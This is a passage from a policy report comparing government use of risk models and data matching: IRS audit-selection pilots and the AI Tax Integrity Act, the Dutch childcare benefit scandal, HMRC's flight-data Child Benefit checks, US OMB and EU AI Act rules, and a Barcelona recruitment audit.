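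### Staff losses and thinner records

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reports that the IRS wants to use more AI but has lost many of the people who would build it. Between January and May 2025, the agency's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff. The team that oversees the agency's AI projects lost more than three quarters of its employees and contractors. An indefinite hiring freeze was still in force, and the IRS had not worked out which skills it lacked.

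An official in the research unit told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit, because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. GAO does not name the model, so it is unclear whether it was one of the EITC pilots. The same concern applies to all of them, since flagging a return brings in no revenue until someone audits it.

Officials also expected the shortage of auditors to make future models worse. Fewer audits produce fewer recorded outcomes, which may leave the IRS with too few to train new models or to update old ones when a change in tax law leads people to make different mistakes. This probably won't be a problem soon for EITC claims as a whole. If a third of the 86,521 audits begun in fiscal year 2024 went unanswered, more than 57,000 would still have received a reply. The lack of outcomes would matter sooner for uncommon types of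 claim and for checking error rates in smaller groups of taxpayers.

A companion report by TIGTA, on the divisions that audit small businesses and large companies, recommended that the IRS use audit results in monitoring and refining its selection models. That recommendation was still open in January 2026.

### Whether the IRS still checks for racial gaps

In 2023 the Treasury told its agencies to review their enforcement regularly for unwarranted disparities, including by race, and to correct them quickly. After TIGTA's report in May 2025, the IRS agreed to adopt a standard annual process for monitoring the demographics of the people it selects for audit, "consistent with law and regulation". It has published no results from such a process, and it is not publicly known whether the process began. The research unit that lost the 63 employees would do this work, because it estimates taxpayers'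 race.

The IRS had also given GAO a timetable for its six recommendations. It planned to present the three no-change rates at a review in June 2025, finish an analysis of possible demographic bias by September, and have guidance on using fairness research in its audit plans by January 2026. A wider process for reviewing the selection algorithms, begun in January 2023, could take three or four years. In July 2026 GAO still listed all six recommendations as open, but its notes on the agency's progress dated from January 2025, so the IRS may have done more since then.

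### A new pilot proposed in Congress

Some members of Congress want the IRS to run another pilot. The AI Tax Integrity Act (H.R. 9501), sponsored by Republican Vern Buchanan and Democrat Steven Horsford, would require the Treasury to use AI to find inaccurate returns. *H.R. 9501, AI Tax Integrity Act of 2026* (2026), a one-page summary from the House Ways and Means Committee, cites witnesses who urged the IRS to use AI instead of relying on old systems and tens of thousands of new auditors. Their advice is hard to reconcile with one official's doubt that the agency had enough auditors to use the model it was already developing. AI may replace some staff in cases a computer can settle, such as duplicate returns, but a disputed claim for a child still needs an examiner.

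In June 2025 the IRS's inventory listed 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud detection, 18 of them in operation, and the 2024 scoring model uses machine learning to rank returns for audit. Yet the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9501, the "AI Tax Integrity Act of 2026"* (2026), written by Congress's tax analysts, states that the IRS has no programme that uses AI to identify inaccurate returns. This is wrong unless the analysts meant something narrower. They expected the bill to have a negligible effect on revenue.

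The bill originally named fraudulent EITC claims as a target. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9501* (2026) broadened this to fraudulent claims for any credit, deduction or refund, by individuals or businesses. The pilot would also cover identity theft and paid preparers who hide their part in a return. It would run for 18 months to two years, and GAO would then report on the fraud detected, the money recovered and how accurately the tools identified fraudulent returns.

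These measures would leave the main questions about the earlier pilots unanswered. The bill does not require error rates by race, sex or any other group, or specify how to count a taxpayer who never replies. The pilot would also have to find inaccurate returns, but GAO would report on how well the tools identified fraudulent ones. Most people who misunderstand the rules about which relative may claim a child are not committing fraud, so the result would depend heavily on how GAO separated error from fraud. Congress could wait three years after passing the bill for an answer, given the time allowed for setting up the pilot and writing the report.

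The House Ways and Means Committee approved the bill by 40 votes to 0 on 1 July 2026 (*Votes of the Committee*, 2026). In a statement that day, Richard Neal, the committee's senior Democrat, supported it as a limited pilot with clear guardrails and called the Treasury secretary's larger promises about AI at the IRS "aspirational" (Rep. Neal's office, 2026). PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Tax Integrity Act of 2026*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August, and the full House does not appear to have voted on it since. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

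## Child benefits: the Dutch risk model and a British data match

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom have both used computers to flag doubtful claims for benefits paid to parents, and both stopped payments to families who were entitled to them. The Dutch used a machine-learning risk model routinely for more than six years. The British tax authority matched two sets of government records, first in a pilot and then for many more families.

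### How the Dutch model chose claims

Dutch parents who use formal childcare can claim a benefit towards its cost. The state pays in advance, based on what parents report, and settles the account after the year ends. A parent who reported something wrongly may then owe a large sum. In 2013, staff at the benefits office, Toeslagen, which was then part of the tax authority, built a risk classification model to catch wrong claims before they were paid.

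According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament, the model ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019 and scored childcare and rent benefit claims awaiting a decision. Staff proposed inputs from experience, and the model kept those that helped separate correct from incorrect claims among thousands that caseworkers had already checked. It also set thresholds, such as the distance between home and nursery at which errors became more common. Each input raised or lowered a claim's risk score, which ran from 0 to 1. Most claims scored close to 0, and the average was 0.05. Staff kept updating the model with newly checked claims, including those it had selected and some chosen at random.

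The childcare version used several dozen inputs, including the type of care, the family's income and benefit debts, the parent's age, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. Parents who paid only a small share of the fees often scored higher, because caseworkers had found more errors in their claims.

Another input recorded whether the parent had Dutch nationality. Someone with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and not being Dutch raised the score. Staff had included this input partly because a criminal group had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses to collect benefits in their names. They had also found more mistakes in claims by people without Dutch nationality, some of whom had trouble applying. A deputy national ombudsman questioned the input in 2013, the year the model went into use. Staff removed it from the childcare version in October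 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) disclosed that a second input, the age of a person's citizen number, was linked to nationality. Staff used it to estimate how long someone had lived in the country.

The office checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as its staff could handle. Over the years it checked about 26,000 childcare claims, some 325 a month, and 67,000 rent claims. A high score delayed the first payment on a new claim, sometimes for months, or the requested increase on an existing one, while a caseworker reviewed the file. The caseworker saw neither the score nor the reasons for it.

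### What caseworkers and the law did

Caseworkers made every decision about entitlement, and the law as they applied it determined how much a parent lost for a mistake, although accounts of the scandal often treat the model as the cause of the harm. Until late 2019, caseworkers could stop the childcare benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or if a parent had not paid a small part of their share of the fees. For example, if the fees were €11,000 a year and the benefit covered €10,000, a parent who paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000 could have to repay the whole €10,000 for being €100 short. The model estimated only how likely a claim was to contain an error, not how serious the error was.

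Many of the errors were missing documents. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's own study of what happened after selection, sampled 600 childcare claims that the model had picked. The sample included 100 claims on which caseworkers had stopped the benefit. Caseworkers had asked for documents from 92 of the parents who made these claims, and 88 had not replied in full. The law required the office to send a reminder before stopping a benefit, but only six of the 88 received one. The office also lost some documents that parents sent.

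These results went back into the model's training data. If staff recorded claims stopped for missing papers as incorrect, as seems likely, the model learned partly to find parents who had trouble answering official letters. A model trained on unanswered IRS audits would have the same fault.

The study compared the sample with 600 childcare claims that the office had checked because the benefit was large. Caseworkers treated the two groups much alike, though they sent the model's group more reminders. Excluding parents whom the researchers had chosen because they were recognised victims of the scandal, 29 percent of each group were recognised victims. The office concluded that it had not handled the model's cases more harshly than others. This is reasonable, but it means only that both groups were treated equally strictly. The researchers did not judge whether any decision had been right.

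### Resignation, fine and compensation

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the finance minister later that year for the unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality.

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by the end of 2025 the recovery agency had assessed nearly all of them. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. About 60 percent received exactly that, and the average was €40,400. Payments totalled just over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised victims. In 2026 the agency still had to deal with parents it had trouble reaching and claims for further losses. The state is also cancelling victims' debts to public bodies from before the end of 2020.

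The model had selected claims from just over 80,000 people. By January 2024 the recovery agency had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims, or about 13 percent of all recognised victims. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the agency had not finished its assessments when the benefits office did this count. Even so, most victims came under scrutiny in other ways.

Staff also used nationality when investigating childcare agencies that they suspected of organised fraud. In two cases, after a tip, they requested the records of all applicants of a particular nationality. The data protection authority ruled this use of nationality discriminatory as well, although it did not depend on the model. The investigations were not fully separate from the model, since staff also attached its scores to their reviews of fraud tips. A 2023 PwC review found that sharing the scores with other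 bodies had not led directly to cuts in benefits.

### Where the Dutch accounts differ

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined only whether the office was allowed to use nationality. The regulator applied data protection law because the EU AI Act did not yet exist. It ruled that using nationality was discriminatory, and also unnecessary because a less intrusive input would have been enough. The office said it had used nationality since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016 because the office had not documented earlier training.

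A 2022 finance ministry analysis compared about 79,000 people whom caseworkers had checked with everyone receiving the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked. The ministry had earlier attributed such patterns partly to low earners receiving the largest benefits, but accepted that it could not rule out bias.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) went further and described the nationality input as racial profiling. Its announcement of the report, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), attributed false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the model, but the numbers do not support this. The model selected about 26,000 childcare claims in all, and caseworkers cut or stopped 60 to 70 percent of them, or at most about 18,000.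 Many of those decisions may have been correct, and a reduced benefit is not an accusation of fraud. Amnesty's Q&A, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), was more careful and called the model a small but important part of the scandal.

An inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reported in February 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation, and that the office had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. It also found that the model lacked statistically relevant inputs, whereas the ministry maintained that staff had used only inputs with predictive value. Both claims could be true if the inputs predicted what caseworkers recorded but were poor predictors of who had claimed too much.

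### No test of errors by group

The official accounts record no test of the model's errors by group before it went into use, and the ministry's description makes it very unlikely that there was one. Staff evaluated the software, the handling of cases and the money it brought in, but they did not review the model's output as a whole until the end of 2019. The parliamentary inquiry found that nobody had corrected for bias. In March 2021, eight months after permanently withdrawing the model, the office adopted a data protection impact assessment, which is meant to identify such risks in advance.

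The 2022 analysis shows which groups the model flagged more often, but not how often it was wrong about each. Caseworkers cut or stopped 60 to 70 percent of the selected claims, but that share is not a reliable measure of the model's precision because it includes claims that failed over a missing document. The claims checked at random could have provided error rates by group, as the IRS's random audits did, if caseworkers had judged them fairly. None of the official accounts reports such rates.

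In September 2021 the benefits office decided to pilot a different kind of tool on 500 rent benefit claims. The tool used fixed signs of confusion, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and the developers chose not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect claims. Caseworkers knew why the tool had picked a claim and told the claimant. In December 2024 the office was running a second pilot of a new rent benefit model, partly to complete a human rights assessment before routine use.

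### The British pilot

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK, but after their claim starts they do not have to confirm it again until the child turns 16. HMRC therefore wanted to find families who had moved abroad without reporting it.

In the British check, HMRC gave the Home Office a list of claimants, and the Home Office returned those whose flight records suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. The check used no learned model or risk score. Both departments knew that the records were unreliable. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that the data came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure. Someone who cancelled at the last minute, or who flew out and came home by ferry,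 could look like an emigrant.

HMRC piloted the check between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff looked at payroll tax records and removed from the check claimants who evidently still had a job in the UK. HMRC then stopped payments to the rest and asked them for proof of residence. The table compares the results with those of the wider roll-out in 2025, as they stood in April 2026.

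| | Pilot | First roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed as entitled after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ruled not entitled | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Families whose payments HMRC stopped | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Of these, entitled to the benefit | 39% | 59% |

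In the pilot, about two in five of the families who lost their payments were entitled to them. HMRC compared the other 61 percent with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit checks and took the result as support for stopping payments immediately. The 61 percent is probably too high, because HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply. The pilot also provided no miss rate, because HMRC investigated only the claimants whom the Home Office had matched.

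HMRC's equality assessment made the same errors look minor by estimating that the checks would affect less than 1 percent of all recipients who were entitled to the benefit. In the pilot, the checks affected 1,411 entitled claimants out of 200,000, or 0.7 percent, which was within the estimate. At the same rate, they would affect about 49,000 of 6.9 million families. HMRC expected these families to face only a small administrative burden.

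### The roll-out of 2025

Before extending the data match in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It also introduced an untested 14-page form with 73 questions for travel to most European countries. The flight data accidentally covered five years instead of 12 months, which made the match more likely to catch parents who had been abroad before their child was born. HMRC noticed this only after the roll-out had begun.

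HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 families by the end of October. It gave them a month to reply, and sent more than half the letters before the first large batch of answers was due. Some of the families lived in Northern Ireland and had flown out of Belfast but returned through the Irish Republic, over a land border with no passenger records. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

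Dropping the early payroll check explains a little over a third of the false alarms. Without the 5,327 families whom the check later cleared, HMRC would still have stopped payments to 8,829 entitled families, about half of the remaining decided cases. HMRC attributes the rest of the difference from the pilot to its later decision to let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK. Some of the families it cleared by phone may not have been entitled, so the 59 percent figure may be too high.

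Early reports gave a more extreme picture. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC had restored payments in about 71 percent of cases by January 2026. HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that it had found only about 5 percent of the families ineligible so far, according to GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*. By April the ineligible share was 38 percent. HMRC had closed 93 percent of the cases of entitled families by the end of December, but only 10 percent of the others. In April it counted 14,156 families as entitled, fewer than the number of payments it had restored by January, so it probably stopped some of the restored payments again.

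### The response of HMRC and Parliament

HMRC realised something was wrong in mid-October, when calls from claimants rose and MPs began to raise cases. Within weeks it stopped opening enquiries, ran the payroll check on everyone affected, apologised and gave families more time. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It estimates that the first roll-out saved £60 million, against an expected £128 million for the year.

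An internal audit in December 2025 found that no senior official had been responsible for the scheme. Operational staff had agreed at a workshop in May to drop the payroll check, without a formal risk assessment. The cross-government board that approved wider use of the data that summer did not know about the change. Its remit covered data sharing, and HMRC considered the payroll check an internal matter.

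Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, told Marks that the affair was "an egregious error from a UK government department". The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, opened its own inquiry.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week and doubled that number in late April. Staff now look at payroll records first, and families have a month to respond before HMRC stops any money. The match also covers ferries and trains, and HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Irish Republic. The National Audit Office wants HMRC to analyse how the risks of fraud and error differ between groups of claimants. HMRC's equality assessment had noted that women, ethnic minorities and people without British nationality are over-represented among claimants, but HMRC has released no error rates for any of these groups.

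### What each authority knew before scaling up

When the Dutch model went into monthly use, its developers knew which inputs were associated with errors in past cases. The official accounts mention no pilot and no estimate of how many families the model would wrongly flag. The office started using the model for two benefits at once and reviewed the overall pattern of selections six years later.

HMRC had far better evidence. At the pilot's rate, it would have stopped payments to about 8,000 entitled families among the 23,794 even if it had left the process unchanged. The pilot also showed that without the payroll check, 46 percent of the families who lost their payments would have been entitled to them, instead of 39 percent. HMRC could have worked this out before the May workshop from figures it already held. The pilot could not have shown the effect of the longer form or the five-year window,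 because it included neither.

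## Rules for public-sector pilots in the United States and the European Union

The Dutch and British benefit checks began without any law written specifically for AI, but the United States and the European Union now have rules that cover many such systems. The American rules are White House instructions to federal agencies, and a new administration can replace those instructions. The EU has a statute, the AI Act, but the EU has postponed the parts most relevant to these systems until at least December 2027.

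### What American agencies must do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the current instructions in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the model's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, health or safety, or their access to education, government services and the like. It can qualify even if an official makes the final decision.

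M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include assessing patients' risk, deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, and detecting fraud against government services. Predicting student results and choosing tax returns to audit are not on the list, so an agency has to judge whether they are high-impact by the general definition. An audit that freezes a family's refund seems to meet that definition. An official can decide in writing that a listed use is not high-impact, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

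Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use. If the vendor will not share the model, staff can send it test cases and examine the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefit with existing procedures and covers costs, data quality, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk.

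Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, invite feedback, and make sure people can intervene. People harmed by a decision should get a prompt human review and an appeal "when appropriate". An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement that would raise the overall risk or seriously impede critical work.

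These rules bind only federal agencies, so they do not cover state dropout scores such as Wisconsin's and Nevada's or the models public colleges buy. They also exclude systems that follow only rules written by people, such as the older part of the IRS's audit selection. The memorandum gives the public no legal rights, so a veteran or taxpayer could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

### The exemption for pilots

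M-25-21 exempts pilots from the safeguards on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. People who may deal with the system must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to decide. The agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable".

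A good argument for some exemption is that a small pilot is often the best way to learn how a model performs on real cases, and heavy requirements could push agencies to skip it. But M-25-21 does not limit how many people a pilot can cover or how long it can last. It also does not require a pilot to measure errors or publish results, so an agency could finish one knowing only that the software worked and staff liked it.

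OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to include pilots in their yearly inventories of AI uses. It defines a pilot as a use in "a limited test or pilot capacity", which does little to settle disputed cases. The public may not see a pilot's entry. GAO found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active AI uses in June 2025 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. More than a quarter of all the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency.

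### What the April 2026 deadline produced

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes their replies and updated inventories.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) completed the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which removed them from the requirements. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA also had one. Its inventory showed that an independent review was still missing, although a spokesperson had said the proper guardrails were in place. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact.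 The departments of Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation and Commerce did not answer FedScoop or post an update. Few agencies used waivers.

Some of the reclassifications were probably right, since a general office assistant is rarely used to decide what happens to anyone. The deadline also made agencies sort their systems and withdraw a few. But a completed inventory field shows only that an agency reports having tested a system, and doesn't show how often the system was wrong.

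### The withdrawn duty to compare groups

OMB's previous instructions, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, named several uses that M-25-21 does not. They included projecting student outcomes, assessing suicide risk and "determining who is subject to a financial audit", which appears to include tax audits.

For systems like these, M-24-10 required agencies to test under real conditions whether accuracy or precision differed significantly between demographic groups. They had to check whether other inputs could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, and reduce any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions. Agencies also had to tell people when AI had contributed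 to a decision against them.

M-24-10 exempted agencies from its requirements only when they were evaluating a product they might buy or doing the testing needed to meet those requirements, for example under controlled conditions. Pilots on real cases were not exempt. The memo encouraged agencies to use pilots as the last stage of testing, with monitoring and safeguards in place.

The duty to compare groups took effect on 1 December 2024 and lasted four months, until OMB replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025. Agencies could request extensions of up to a year, so some may never have had to comply.

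M-25-21 keeps most of the safeguards in earlier federal AI policy, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes the testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waivers that survived. But on fairness, M-25-21 only asks agencies to describe any data on protected groups, consider effects on civil rights and watch for breaches of civil rights law, so an agency can comply without calculating a miss rate for any group. M-25-21 also doesn't require agencies to tell people that AI was involved, and people who don't know a model flagged them have little reason to appeal.

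### How the EU classes these systems

The AI Act of 2024 imposes its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one.

| Field | What the AI Act treats as high-risk | What this means for the models described here |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone can have, detecting cheating in tests | Predicting dropout is not named, so the class depends on what the college does with the score |
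| Health | AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment; deciding eligibility for public healthcare; emergency triage | A tool that predicts depression is covered if it counts as such a device |
| Public benefits | Judging eligibility for essential benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | A model that selects benefit claims for checking is probably covered |
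| Tax | No entry for choosing whom to audit | An audit-selection model is probably not covered |

The preamble to the Act adds that tools made for the administrative work of tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. But a tool's classification depends on its task as well as the institution using it. If a tax authority decides benefit claims, as the Dutch one did, its tools for that task would come under the entry for benefits. A tool for a refundable credit like the EITC would be a borderline case, because the credit is part of the tax system but works much like a benefit.

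The Act exempts some listed uses from the high-risk class, for example if the system only prepares material for a human decision and poses no significant risk. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Calculating risk scores from personal records is almost always profiling, so few of the models described here could qualify. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how to classify systems, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

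For high-risk systems, the developer must examine the training data for bias and prepare technical documentation before the system goes into use. The documentation must state how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant for. Neither American memorandum is as explicit about what a developer must document, although M-24-10 came close. Public bodies that use a system listed in Annex III must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who might be harmed. They could do this without measuring any errors, so any error figures would have to come from the developer.

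### Postponed dates and tests on real people

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

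Public authorities may have even longer to comply. A system already in use when the high-risk rules take effect generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that introduces a model in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before it had to comply. Data protection and equality law, which the Dutch regulator relied on, applies throughout.

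The amendment also makes it easier to check for bias. Authorities that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose if other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Under the regulation, this permission does not oblige them to look for bias. Nationality is not classed as sensitive data, so the Dutch benefits office could have compared its model's errors by nationality without this permission.

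The AI Act has no general exemption for pilots. A developer can test an unfinished high-risk system on real people, but needs a regulator's approval of the test plan and normally their informed consent. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

These conditions protect people much better than the American ones, but they could make some useful pilots impossible. Few people making false claims would volunteer for a fraud check, so a test on volunteers would reveal little about precision. A year is also too short to find out whether a first-year student graduates. Authorities would have to rely more on past records for such systems, despite the weaknesses caused by proxy labels and unexamined cases.

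### Three cases under these rules

The VA's suicide-risk model, the IRS's pilots and the Dutch childcare benefit model show how much depends on the date and the label.

| Case | Measurement of error by group before use | Escape by calling it a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| VA suicide-risk model | Required by M-24-10, not by M-25-21 | Not plausible for a model that scores six million patients a month |
| IRS audit-selection pilots | Probably required by M-24-10, not by M-25-21 | Possible under M-25-21, which would also lift the other safeguards |
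| Dutch childcare benefit model | Probably required by the AI Act for a new system from 2 December 2027 | Difficult, because of the time limit, approval and consent |

The VA put its revised model into use in June 2025, two months after OMB withdrew the requirement to compare groups. The original model was subject to that requirement for four months. A rule that requires a test does not by itself let outsiders check the result, and the VA has not published its fairness figures.

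The IRS pilots are the easiest to exempt from the safeguards because they are limited and temporary, and the opt-out condition would hardly apply, since few people would expect to be able to opt out of a tax audit. Yet a pilot is a good time for the IRS to compare errors between groups, before it decides whether to expand. The exemption allows this comparison but leaves the agency to decide whether to make it.

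The Dutch model would face the strictest rule of the three, but only if it were introduced after the deadline. It ran for more than six years, so it could not have counted as a six-month test. The British flight-data match wrongly stopped thousands of payments, but it would probably fall outside both sets of rules, even if they applied in the UK, because it used no learned model.

### What an independent audit took in Barcelona

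*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit published in August 2026, shows that checking a live system from outside takes a lot of work. It examined how Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, chose which jobseekers to put forward to employers. Staff search a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and draw up a shortlist. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

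The agency gave the auditors about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The records included sex, age, country of origin, education, the offered salary and how far the candidate got. EU research funding paid for the audit and limited it to bias and fairness.

Overall, women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, but the auditors found larger gaps when they separated the records by type of job.

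| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

The ratios for the middle salary band and for full-time jobs fall below the usual minimum of 0.8. The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The auditors could not tell whether the agency had failed to reach older people or someone had removed them from the data.

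An audit of 2017 or 2022 alone would also have been misleading. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. But the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from around 18 to around 9 percent, so the smaller gap does not prove that the process had become fairer.

Even with this access, large parts of the process stayed hidden. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches or ranks people, just as the Ontario college's vendor kept control of its model. The agency did not record which search terms staff used, whom the search left out or why staff rejected someone. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the effects of the software from those of staff decisions or the mix of candidates. The audit also had no data on skills and experience, so it could not determine which candidates were suitable or measure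 false alarms and misses. It measured differences in who was selected, which may or may not be errors.

Some of the data is also uncertain. The paper reports that 24 percent of records lack the candidate's gender, but its counts of more than 240,000 records each for men and women would leave at most about 3 percent without one. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the rate for men, but this result is based on 285 records and about ten shortlistings, and Galdón-Clavell treats it as indicative only.

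The audit appeared nearly four years after the last record it covers, so it cannot show how the service works now. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public bodies monitor such systems continuously and make access to documentation, test results and data a condition of buying them. The agency does not know whether TalentClue uses simple keyword matching or a learned model, so it may be unable to tell whether the AI Act covers the platform. The agency would not need the vendor's help to start recording its staff's search terms and reasons for rejection.
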